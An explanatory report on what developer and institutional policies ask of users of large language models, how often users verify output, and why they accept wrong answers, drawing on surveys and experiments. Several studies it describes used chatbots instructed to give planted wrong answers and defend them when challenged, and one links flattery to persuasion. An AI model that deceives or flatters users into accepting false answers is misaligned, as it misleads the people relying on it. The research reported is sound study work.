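# Responsible use of large language models: what the rules ask of users and why they are hard to enforce

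## What policies mean by responsible use

Responsible use of large language models is the conduct that developers, employers, courts, universities and public bodies ask of people who work with systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most policies mainly ask users to check what the system produces, declare that they used it and take responsibility for the result. Deliberate misuse, such as fraud, is a separate problem. These duties matter most for well-meaning or indifferent users who pass on a false statement without noticing.

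In April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case with legal citations that an AI tool had made up or garbled. The firm had trained its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", but nobody there caught the errors before filing. An opposing firm found them, and nine days after the filing a Sullivan & Cromwell partner wrote to the judge to apologise.

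### Why fluent output can be false

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next fragment well. When a user asks a question, the program computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers then train it further towards answers that people or automated tests rate highly, and many products can also search the web before they answer. But the basic step does not check the text against a record of facts. The likely continuation is usually true when the training text covers a subject well, but when coverage is thin the program can still produce one that is just as grammatical and confident.

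A model can produce a correctly formatted legal citation for a case that does not exist. An American case citation consists of a case name, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page and a year, and a model can fill in each of these with something of the right form. *How to review generative AI outputs*, the Government of British Columbia's guide for its staff, tells employees that web links in an answer may also be outdated, lead nowhere or point to unrelated material.

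Such errors are usually called hallucinations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people respond to these errors, defines them as plausible output that is unfaithful to the relevant source, policy, evidence or context. In guidance from March 2026, the University of Edinburgh records the objection that the word "hallucination" makes the software sound human and moves responsibility away from the developers. "Plausible" is the important part of the definition because readers ordinarily take detail as a sign that the writer looked something up, and that inference fails with a language model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, warns in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) that output may appear accurate because of its level of detail and still contain material errors.

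### The four duties

Policies differ in length and tone, but four duties recur: checking the output, disclosing that a model was used, remaining accountable for the result, and keeping to permitted purposes.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require individual ChatGPT users to evaluate output for accuracy and fitness for their purpose before using or sharing it, with human review "as appropriate". Anthropic's equivalent terms for Claude sound stricter. They tell users not to rely on any output, or on any action Claude takes for them in other software, without independently confirming its accuracy. Read literally, the clause applies to a suggested synonym as much as to a drug dose, and it is hard to imagine anyone complying in full. Neither company's terms explain how to evaluate or confirm an answer, how far a user has to go, or what would make a confirmation independent.

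Advice pages add a little. In OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use of AI* (2026) the procedure for checking facts takes up only a few lines: double-check critical facts with trusted sources and, when the model has searched the web, open the links and verify the details. The user has to work out which facts are critical. The Government of British Columbia is unusually specific by comparison. It asks staff to look up

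- names of people, places and organisations
- dates, numbers and statistics
- references to laws, policies and procedures
- quotations and citations

and to do so in official websites, original documents or data, and peer-reviewed publications. Staff should also read a long answer for contradictions between its parts.

In the blog post *AI Output*, Hom (2026), an auditor at the insurer MetLife, describes checking a model's output more carefully when more depends on it. She looks quickly over a summary of a team discussion but always carefully reviews anything that goes into a final audit report. She opens each source herself and recalculates any number that will be used in a decision. She also asks the model to list its assumptions and uncertainties, and sometimes runs the same task through several AI tools. These last two checks are weaker than opening the source or redoing the calculation,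 which test the answer against something outside any model. A model's account of its uncertainties is more model output, and two models may share an error.

Even these fuller texts leave practical questions open. The province does not tell its staff how long a review should take, how many claims to check in a long document, or what to do when the original source is unavailable. Sullivan & Cromwell's office manual required lawyers to check every answer and citation independently, for "both substantive and non-substantive accuracy", but a rule to check everything gives the reader of a long draft no guidance on where to begin.

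Disclosure policies differ in whom they protect. The consumer OpenAI terms forbid users to represent output as human-generated when it was not, but a user can comply by saying nothing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which the policy tracker ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, requires disclosure in some cases. Anyone who receives advice or is the subject of a decision in a high-risk area such as law or medicine must be told clearly that AI helped produce it, though not which model. Businesses that offer consumers a chatbot must tell them that they are dealing with AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. For readers and examiners, Anthropic forbids users to submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution, and the University of Edinburgh asks staff and students to reference their use of AI in research and writing. OpenAI suggests keeping conversation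 links or logs where an employer or school expects disclosure, which would at least let someone else see what the model contributed.

Remaining accountable means answering for the output as if one had written it. OpenAI's *Business terms* make business customers "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". Anthropic explains the duty for high-risk recommendations in more detail than most, listing eleven areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment, in which a qualified person must "meaningfully review" a recommendation before anyone acts on it or receives it as advice. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate output in that field, a licence where the law requires one, and the authority to change the recommendation. The reviewer also remains responsible for its accuracy. The requirement does not cover general information, internal drafting and research,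 or some decisions wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim. Anthropic does not define what makes a review meaningful.

Accountability clauses also protect the companies. Both developers supply their consumer services "as is" and cap their own liability at the greater of $100 or the user's recent payments. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such disclaimers as a way for developers to shift the burden of liability. There is a fair case for putting the duty on the user, who is often the only person who knows what the answer is for. But the companies' interest in limiting liability may help explain why the clauses are so broad and the instructions for checking outputs so thin. A clause that limits liability has to cover every output, and it protects the company whether or not users learn how to check. A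 contract between developer and user also does not settle what either owes to others. Sullivan & Cromwell answered to the judge under the court's rules, and in a case that Blanchard and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its website's chatbot had told a customer.

Most forbidden purposes involve deliberate harm, such as weapons or fraud, but a few affect ordinary work. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid academic dishonesty and the automation of high-stakes actions in areas such as employment, insurance or medicine without human review. They also forbid building tools that give others tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. OpenAI's January 2026 terms for individual subscribers also forbid any use of output about a person that could have a legal or material impact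 on that person, even with human review. Someone who screens job applicants with a personal ChatGPT account could therefore comply with the usage policies and still break the terms.

Developers can enforce limits on what a model is used for more readily than the other duties. They can see a request for weapon designs in the conversation, but they normally can't see whether a user later opened a cited case or told a client about using the model. Anthropic monitors use of its products and may warn, limit or suspend a user it suspects of a violation.

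### Two kinds of safeguard

Blanchard and colleagues divide organisations' responses to hallucination into system-side and user-side safeguards. A system-side safeguard is built into the model, the product or the process, and works whether or not the user takes care. One example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software fetches passages from a trusted collection of documents and the model composes its answer from them. A user-side safeguard works only if the user acts on it. Examples are disclaimers, labels, expressions of uncertainty, and the duties to check and to disclose. A list of sources under an answer is also a user-side safeguard, even though the developer builds it into the product, because it helps reveal errors only if somebody opens the sources.

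Human review is harder to classify. Blanchard and colleagues count it as system-side when a person vets output before it reaches the user. That is right from the recipient's position, since a doctor's review protects a patient without her having to do anything. But the doctor now has to read fluent text that may be false, and the protection is only as good as the doctor's attention. Requiring a person to review output before it takes effect, commonly called having a "human in the loop", moves the burden of care to somebody better qualified but still depends on that person's care.

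### Suspecting, checking and relying

"The user failed to check" can describe several failures, which Blanchard and colleagues separate. Skepticism is recognising that a particular answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is comparing the answer with one or more other sources, and attempting it is distinct from succeeding, because a person may check and still miss the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision.

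A user can be skeptical of a model's output, verify it, or avoid relying on it, in almost any combination. A lawyer may doubt a citation but file it without checking. Another may look up the case and confirm that it exists, but the check fails because they don't notice that the quoted sentence isn't in it. A third may remove a citation because it looks odd, and so avoid relying on it without finding out whether it was false.

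A reader may become skeptical because of something in the answer, such as an inconsistency or a conflict with what they already know. They may also be skeptical because they know that some types of content, such as citations, figures and medical guidance, deserve suspicion even when an answer looks sound. This second kind of skepticism matters more when a false answer has no visible flaw, and British Columbia's list of details to look up is in effect an attempt to encourage it.

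Researchers have mostly measured reliance, the last step in this process. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies, all of which examine reliance, while six examine verification and two examine skepticism. When a participant accepts a wrong answer, measuring reliance alone does not show whether she never doubted it, doubted it but didn't bother to check, or checked and missed the error. These failures need different remedies, since a warning might help someone who never doubted the answer but would do little for someone who looked in the wrong place. The review mainly covers chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients or employees, who usually have no duty to check the answers. The same distinctions apply to professionals and contributors who submit work under a rule, although their position is different.

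### The chain behind a user-side safeguard

For a duty to check to stop a false statement, several things have to happen in order:

1. The user knows the rule.
2. The user suspects that the answer may be wrong, or treats all output as suspect.
3. The user checks.
4. The check finds the error.
5. The user corrects it before relying on the answer.

If any of these steps fails, the user passes the error on. A gatekeeper, meaning whoever accepts or rejects the work, then has to notice it. A penalty comes too late to prevent that error, so its role is to deter the next one.

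The success rates of the first five steps multiply. If, for illustration, each step succeeded nine times in ten when the step before it had succeeded, the whole sequence would succeed 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59 per cent. Roughly two errors in five would get through, even though each step looks reliable. Improving one step cannot raise the total above what the others allow. For example, if users checked every answer but found only half the errors, the other half would remain however well they knew the rule.

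Sullivan & Cromwell controlled access to generative AI tools about as strictly as an employer can. Lawyers had to complete two training modules first, and the firm tracked completion. In its letter to the court, the firm said that the lawyers had not followed its AI policy and that its ordinary review of citations, a separate safeguard, had not caught the resulting errors. That review also missed mistakes that the firm attributed at least partly to people. There were around three dozen corrections, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*, and some were for clerical errors unrelated to AI. The firm's review process was therefore already missing errors before lawyers began using language models.

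The check that finally worked came from a reader with a reason to look for faults. Opposing lawyers gain by finding faults in a motion, whereas a manager skimming a report or a volunteer sorting through submitted code has less to gain and often less time. If any step fails, the safeguard fails unless someone at a later step makes up for it, so each step needs to be examined separately, starting with how often users check at all.

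## How often users check what they are given

Published estimates of how often people check a language model's answers range from about 1% to more than 50% of the time. Much of this variation comes from what the researchers counted. Some asked people about their habits, some analysed conversations, and others recorded what people clicked on or pasted. All of these methods miss some checks, and some also count behaviour that may be unrelated to checking.

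### What people say they do

Writers on the subject often repeat that 66 per cent of employees rely on AI output without evaluating it. The figure comes from a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, carried out between November 2024 and January 2025. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), Melbourne Business School's announcement of the survey, reports the finding in the present tense, as something that many employees do.

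The question was about something narrower. Gillespie and colleagues asked employees how often, at work, they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information". The 66 per cent includes everyone who did not answer "never". An employee who skipped one check in two years of daily use belongs in it, alongside a colleague who has never checked anything. The full answers, with those of students to the equivalent questions, look less alarming but are still poor:

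| How often respondents had... | Never | Rarely | Sometimes to very often |
|---|---|---|---|
| relied on AI output without evaluating it (employees) | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| relied on AI output without evaluating it (students) | 24% | 27% | 49% |
| made mistakes in their work due to AI (employees) | 44% | 25% | 31% |
| made mistakes in their work due to AI (students) | 35% | 26% | 39% |

In answer to a separate question, 56 per cent of employees said they verify the accuracy of AI output "most of the time" or "always" before using it, 40 per cent said "rarely" or "sometimes", and 4 per cent said "never". Only 34 per cent had never relied on output without evaluating it, so at least 22 per cent must usually verify output but have used it without doing so at least once.

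People who check AI's output more can also report more lapses. Among employees with some training in AI, 63 per cent reported complacent or inappropriate use, compared with 46 per cent of those without. The trained employees were also more likely to engage critically with AI most of the time (53 per cent compared with 40). Gillespie and colleagues found the difference in complacent use after accounting for how often people used AI. One possible reason is that people who know more about AI's errors recognise, and so report, more of their own lapses.

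The 56 per cent of employees who had made mistakes because of AI also includes anyone who had done so only once. The question did not separate mistakes that a check would have caught from others, such as misreading a correct answer. Although 57 per cent of respondents admitted that they had hidden their use of AI or passed its output off as their own, Gillespie and colleagues warn that the survey may understate careless use, because people tend to describe their own conduct favourably even in anonymous surveys.

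Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked about verification in an online survey made up mostly of open questions. It ran in the same winter as the Melbourne survey but was smaller, with 192 participants, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used language models, 38 per cent said they always verify the output, 51 per cent said they do so selectively, and 11 per cent said they never do. The group was probably more alert to errors than most users, because the researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and 82 per cent of the users already knew about hallucinations.

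Some of the 38 per cent reported always verifying output but said elsewhere in their answers that they relied uncritically on summaries a model had written. Perhaps they did not think of a summary as information that needs checking, since they had supplied the original text themselves. After seeing the survey's example of a hallucination, one participant began to worry about all the texts that ChatGPT had already summarised for them.

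One participant who verified selectively was more likely to check when a wrong answer would do more harm, when they knew too little to judge the answer, or when the answer seemed illogical. The first two are sensible reasons to check. Waiting for an answer to seem illogical is much less reliable, because hallucinations are plausible. Yet several participants said they checked only when something looked wrong or strange.

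The two surveys differ in their samples, wording and purpose, but in both, about a third of users say they always check the output (34 per cent in the Melbourne survey and 38 per cent in the German-speaking one). Both figures are nearly two years old and depend on people's memory of a habit that few have any reason to track.

### What conversations show

Anthropic (2026) avoided relying on users' memory by analysing conversations directly. For its *AI Fluency Index*, published in February, the company used an automated tool to look for eleven behaviours in 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026. Each conversation had several exchanges between the user and Claude. The behaviours included clarifying a goal, giving examples, and three kinds of scrutiny: checking facts, questioning the model's reasoning, and noticing that context was missing.

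In 12.3 per cent of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users scrutinised Claude's work less in these conversations than in the rest, at least visibly. They were less likely to notice missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7) or question the reasoning (3.1). But they put more work into their requests, and were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 points), specify a format (14.5) and provide examples (13.4).

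Anthropic suggests several explanations. Users may treat a polished document as finished because it looks finished. Accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an app's appearance, than in a legal analysis. Or users may have tested the result elsewhere, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. Running a program is often a better test than asking a model about it, and Anthropic would not see the user do it. The data are correlational, so they do not show which explanation is right.

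Anthropic cannot see the checks that users make outside the chat, and this affects more than the figures for artifacts. Conversation logs record skepticism fairly well but verification poorly. If a user doubts a date in one of Claude's answers, for example, Anthropic can count a question about it in the chat, but it learns that the user looked the date up in an encyclopedia only if they come back and mention it.

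The sample also leaves out people who took the first answer and stopped there, who may be the least careful users. In 85.7 per cent of the conversations Anthropic included, users refined their work over successive exchanges. These users were 5.6 times as likely as the others to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to notice missing context. Anthropic therefore recommends staying in the conversation. But part of the difference may arise because longer conversations give users more chances to do each of these things, and Anthropic counted a behaviour if it occurred at least once.

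### What happens after a doubt

To see whether scrutiny removes errors, researchers have to know where the errors are. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted them. They gave 77 participants from two universities a chatbot built on the model GPT-4 and set them three tasks with a limit of 15 minutes for each trial:

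- ranking 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert
- summarising a 700-word scientific article
- planning a trip to Copenhagen

The researchers had instructed the chatbot to recommend a wrong ranking, alter eleven facts from the article, supply twenty false travel details, and defend these errors if a participant challenged them. Participants could use a search engine, and a browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing, pasting and pauses. For the article and the trip, Liu and colleagues measured over-reliance by how many planted errors remained in the finished work. For the ranking, they compared each participant's scores with and without the chatbot.

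They then cut the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar stretches, and looked for groups whose members had relied on the chatbot unusually heavily or lightly. They found five patterns. In the trip task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and did not edit the text. Those who relied on it less pasted one to three times and sometimes edited afterwards. In the summary task, heavy users scrolled quickly to an obvious place on the page and moved long blocks of text, while lighter users changed particular words. Lighter users also spent time reading the task before they turned to the chatbot. In the ranking task, they read its answer and then worked through the items themselves, while heavy users went back to the chatbot for each item.

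The fifth pattern matters most for interpreting conversation logs. Nine participants in the ranking task paused for a long time and wrote and rewrote a follow-up question, but were still among the heavy reliers. One described asking for the results, explaining why they disagreed, and then being persuaded ("it convinced me"). These participants acted on their doubts by questioning the same chatbot that had made the error. Anthropic's method would probably count such a conversation as one in which the user questioned the model's reasoning, which is supposed to be a good sign.

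The experiment made this outcome more likely because the chatbot was instructed not to back down. An ordinary model might have corrected itself. Liu and colleagues also note that the deadline may have pushed people towards pasting, that little was at stake, and that the patterns are correlations. Some of the patterns appeared in only one task. The study therefore illustrates what careless use looks like but does not estimate how common it is in ordinary work.

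### Links that nobody opens

Outside the laboratory, the easiest check to record is whether someone opens a cited source. Google now puts an AI Overview, a written summary with links to supporting web pages, above the results of some searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing in March 2025 of 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software for the Pew Research Center. About 18 per cent of their searches produced an overview. They opened one of its cited sources in about 1 per cent of their visits to pages with an overview.

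They also clicked on ordinary search results less often, after 8 per cent of visits to pages with an overview against 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26 per cent of visits to pages with an overview, against 16 per cent without. These differences held when the researchers allowed for the length and form of the query and for individual habits, but the data are not enough to establish that the overviews caused them.

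For the 1 per cent figure, Chapekis and colleagues counted only the next page that a person visited and only the first three sources in each overview. They collected the overviews in April, after the browsing had taken place, so some may have differed from what people saw. The figure also leaves out anyone who checked the summary by opening an ordinary result or running another search. Including people who went straight to an ordinary result gives a more generous limit of roughly 9 per cent of visits, but many of them were presumably looking for something to read rather than checking the summary.

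People say they click on links far more often than Pew's tracking data shows. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025. Of those who had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week, 33 per cent said that they always or often click on its links, 37 per cent that they sometimes do, and 28 per cent that they rarely or never do. The institute's researchers describe these answers as broadly in line with Pew's data, but that is hard to accept. If a third of people click in just one search in four, and nobody else ever clicks, clicks should still follow about 8 per cent of visits. This assumes that frequent clickers search about as much as everyone else, but they would have to search very little to bring the figure down to Pew's 1 per cent.

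Among people who use chatbots for news, 42 per cent say they always or often click through to the original source, as the journalists' network GIJN reported from the Reuters Institute's 2026 research. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts the share at 4 per cent of all respondents in 27 countries and territories, but only 9 per cent of them used chatbots for news. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* misreads the 4 per cent figure as evidence that almost nobody clicks through.

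A click is also weak evidence that a user checked the answer. Among chatbot users who do click through, 51 per cent told the Reuters Institute that they wanted more detail, while The Decoder reports that 44 per cent wanted to verify facts and 43 per cent to look into the source. In the 2025 survey, 46 per cent of people who trusted AI search answers clicked regularly, compared with 20 per cent of those who distrusted them. If people used the links mainly to settle doubts, the opposite would be expected. But the Reuters Institute researchers acknowledge that people may come to trust the answers because they have opened the sources and found that they match.

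People may check answers less as they get used to AI tools. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey by the polling company Ipsos for the AOP, an association of online publishers. Only 26 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in a response, compared with 34 per cent for a Google search with an AI Overview. About a quarter of monthly users of AI Mode, Google's chat-like version of search, finished their search without leaving it, as did almost 40 per cent of daily users. Publishers lose visitors when people don't click, so the AOP has an interest in the result. Daily users may also ask different kinds of questions from occasional users.

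Opening the links would sometimes have revealed a problem. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0 per cent of them, though an unsupported claim may still be true. They also found that the quality of a source had little to do with whether it supported the claim, so a reputable name under a summary is no substitute for opening the page.

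Some answers give users no source to check. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,481 overviews that Google gave in answer to medical questions and found that 327 cited no source. Citations were less likely for longer, more complex and riskier questions, where a careful reader would most want them.

### Why the estimates differ, and what remains

Survey error explains part of the gap between how often people say they check and how often they are observed checking. In *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026), a Reuters Institute podcast about its survey, the researcher Amy Ross Arguedas explains that people may not remember what they did, or may give the answer they think reflects well on them. Both problems are probably worse for checking than for most habits, because checking is a small act that people know they should do.

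But survey answers would still differ from the tracking data even if respondents were honest and had perfect recall, because surveys measure how many people say they check, while trackers measure how often they do. Someone who gets 200 answers a month from a search engine or chatbot and checks the three that matter can truthfully say that they verify anything important, but a tracker would record a rate of 1.5 per cent. Their conduct may also be reasonable. Nobody needs to open three sources to confirm a shop's closing time, and a low click rate across all searches does not show how people treat a drug dose or a legal citation. The most useful figure would be how often people check answers where an error would do harm, and none of these researchers measured it.

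The remaining estimates therefore depend on what a policy requires. If it requires users to check every output, as Anthropic's consumer terms do, about a third say they comply. The true share is probably lower, because some of the people who told Ryser and colleagues that they always verify also accepted summaries without checking them. If it requires only that employees usually verify output before using it, a little over half say they do. Between 4 and 11 per cent say they never verify. In everyday searching, where no employer or court requires checking, people open the cited source about once in a hundred times and go straight to any listed page less than one time in ten.

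## Why users accept wrong answers

Users often can't tell which answers are wrong, because a language model writes false answers in the same fluent style as true ones. This makes it risky to check only a few.

Over-trust can develop in steps. A user asks a question and within seconds gets a complete, well-written reply that is wrong, with nothing in the wording to show it. She may have no view of her own to compare it with, or may drop a tentative one. She adopts the answer, feels that the question is settled, and becomes more confident than she would have been alone, so she sees less reason to check. Psychologists have tested parts of this sequence by giving people assistants secretly set up to be wrong.

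### Puzzles with a rigged assistant

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments, in which the researchers recorded their hypotheses before analysing the results. The experiments covered 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, each an attempt by one person at one puzzle.

Shaw and Nave's seven puzzles came from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

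In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, along with a short, confident explanation. On any other subject it behaved normally. Participants could consult it or ignore it, and they typed their own final answers.

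People with the assistant opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time. People working alone answered 45.8 per cent of the puzzles correctly, while those with the assistant got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to be correct and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. The two figures for people with the assistant include puzzles where they did not open the chat, so they understate its effect on those who used it.

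The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm than the 79.8 per cent figure. The wrong advice was the intuitive answer to the puzzle, and people working alone were wrong 54 per cent of the time, so many of those who followed the advice would probably have made the same mistake without it.

Participants with access to the assistant rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, against 65.3 for those without it. Participants with access were about 51 per cent accurate, averaged over right and wrong advice. Access raised confidence by about 12 points but accuracy by only about 5. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than the others.

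### Why one acceptance rate is not enough

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. A user who accepts everything accepts all 90 right answers, which looks like good judgement, and all 10 wrong ones, which looks like terrible judgement, though she has exercised no judgement in either case. A user who rejects everything avoids the 10 errors but loses the 90 right answers.

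Now take two people who each accept eight of the ten wrong answers. One accepts 80 per cent of everything at random, and so also accepts 72 of the 90 right answers. The other accepts all 90. Their over-reliance is identical, at 80 per cent, but only the second can tell right from wrong to any degree. To see this, researchers need both rates:

- over-reliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers
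- under-reliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

A simple measure of how well a person distinguishes right answers from wrong ones is the rate at which they accept right answers minus the rate at which they accept wrong ones. It is zero for someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or accepts at random. Researchers have studied under-reliance (rejecting right answers) less than over-reliance, although *The Decision to Verify* (2026) warns that it can be just as harmful.

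Shaw and Nave's participants distinguished poorly in most conditions:

| Condition, when participants opened the chat | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Experiment 3, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
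| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

The second experiment, with 485 people, tested time pressure. Without the assistant, a 30-second limit cut accuracy on a puzzle from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, those under the limit got 71.3 per cent right when its advice was correct, but only 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. The negative difference in the table suggests that hurried users lost what little ability they had to tell good advice from bad, but the statistical test did not establish this.

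In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected wrong advice more than twice as often as the others (42.3 per cent against 20.0) and followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become more selective rather than more suspicious of all advice.

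But motivated participants still did much worse when the assistant was wrong. Their accuracy was 64.2 per cent without the assistant and 45.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong, a gap of about 19 points. For participants with no reward or feedback, the gap was about 12 points (42.4 against 30.7 per cent). These gaps are imprecise because each person did only one puzzle without the assistant, but they provide no evidence that motivated people were harmed less by bad advice. Confidence was also no lower when the advice was wrong than when it was right.

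### Who resisted

People who said they trusted AI more were more easily misled. In the first experiment, participants whose trust score was one standard deviation higher had about three and a half times the odds of following wrong advice. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had odds about three quarters lower. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the assistant.

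Enjoying effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition, also helped. In the first experiment, people with this trait opened the chat less often and did better when it was wrong, but once they had opened it, they were not reliably better at rejecting bad advice. Shaw and Nave did find that they were better at this when all three experiments were pooled. Part of the protection seems to come from trying the puzzle before asking for help.

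### Surrender and offloading

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for when a user adopts an AI's answer as her own with little or no deliberation. They start from the common division of thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, and add a System 3 for reasoning that happens outside the brain, in software such as an AI model.

In cognitive offloading, a person hands over one step of a problem and keeps control of the rest. A shopkeeper who multiplies prices on a calculator has decided what to multiply and why, and will notice if a few loaves of bread come to £4,000. A person who pastes the whole problem into a chatbot and copies out the result has also handed over the choice of method, and may have no idea what answer to expect. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses this distinction to interpret its finding that generative AI reduced both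 the time students spent on maths problems and what they learned from them. Calculators and spreadsheets had saved time without a comparable loss of knowledge.

Shaw and Nave estimated how common surrender was from all the trials in which a participant consulted the assistant and it was wrong. In 73.2 per cent of these trials, participants followed the advice, which was counted as surrender. In 19.7 per cent, they rejected it and answered correctly, which was counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1 per cent, they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. With rewards and feedback, surrender fell to 57.9 per cent.

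These labels describe the final answer, not the thinking behind it. Someone who worked through the explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, and so does someone who had already thought of 10 cents and opened the chat to confirm it. Someone who ignored the advice and solved the puzzle alone counts as offloading, although she delegated nothing. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, nine heavily reliant participants wrote careful challenges to the chatbot, so it is hard to say they didn't deliberate. The 73.2 per cent is therefore a sound measure of over-reliance on wrong answers, but it probably overestimates surrender.

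### What automation research had already found

Pilots, plant operators and doctors worked with fallible automatic aids long before language models. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on two problems that others had usually treated separately. Complacency is a failure to monitor an automated process closely enough. It arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Automation bias is a tendency to give too much weight to an aid's output. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it.

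A manager who reviews a long AI-written draft between meetings is dividing her attention, which encourages complacency. If she accepts a false figure, she makes an error of commission. If the draft leaves out an important exception and she doesn't look for one, she makes an error of omission. Shaw and Nave argue that surrender goes further than automation bias because the user stops reasoning altogether, rather than just making particular errors. Their experiments mainly measured whether people opened the chat, whether they followed its advice, how accurate they were and how confident they felt. None of these measures shows directly whether someone had stopped reasoning, so the experiments cannot establish that surrender is different from automation bias.

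*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), however, identifies two features that are new with language models. Their advice comes with a fluent explanation that makes it more credible, and they keep the same voice across many subjects, including those where the user can't check the answer. A collision alarm does only one job, and its operators can learn how often it is wrong. Someone who has found a chatbot reliable on grammar has learned little about its reliability on tax law, even though its answers on both subjects sound alike.

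Conversation also seems to make a language model's advice more persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. Talking with a language model persuaded participants much more than being told only which answer the assistant chose. In another of the four experiments, participants relied on language models 83 per cent of the time and on human advisers 65 per cent of the time, though the human advisers were other participants, not experts. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

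### Explanations that persuade

Earlier experiments suggest that an explanation often fails to expose a bad answer, even though it gives the reader more to examine. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research by Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations increased reliance on language models, while sources helped people reject wrong answers. Both explanations and sources made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. In another experiment, described in *The Decision to Verify*, several people considered a chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense".

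Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared four kinds of explanation. They recruited high-school graduates who knew some science but would struggle with the questions, which came from an entrance examination for Indian engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, and each of the others also saw one kind of explanation: the model's full reasoning text, a summary of that text, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

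| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

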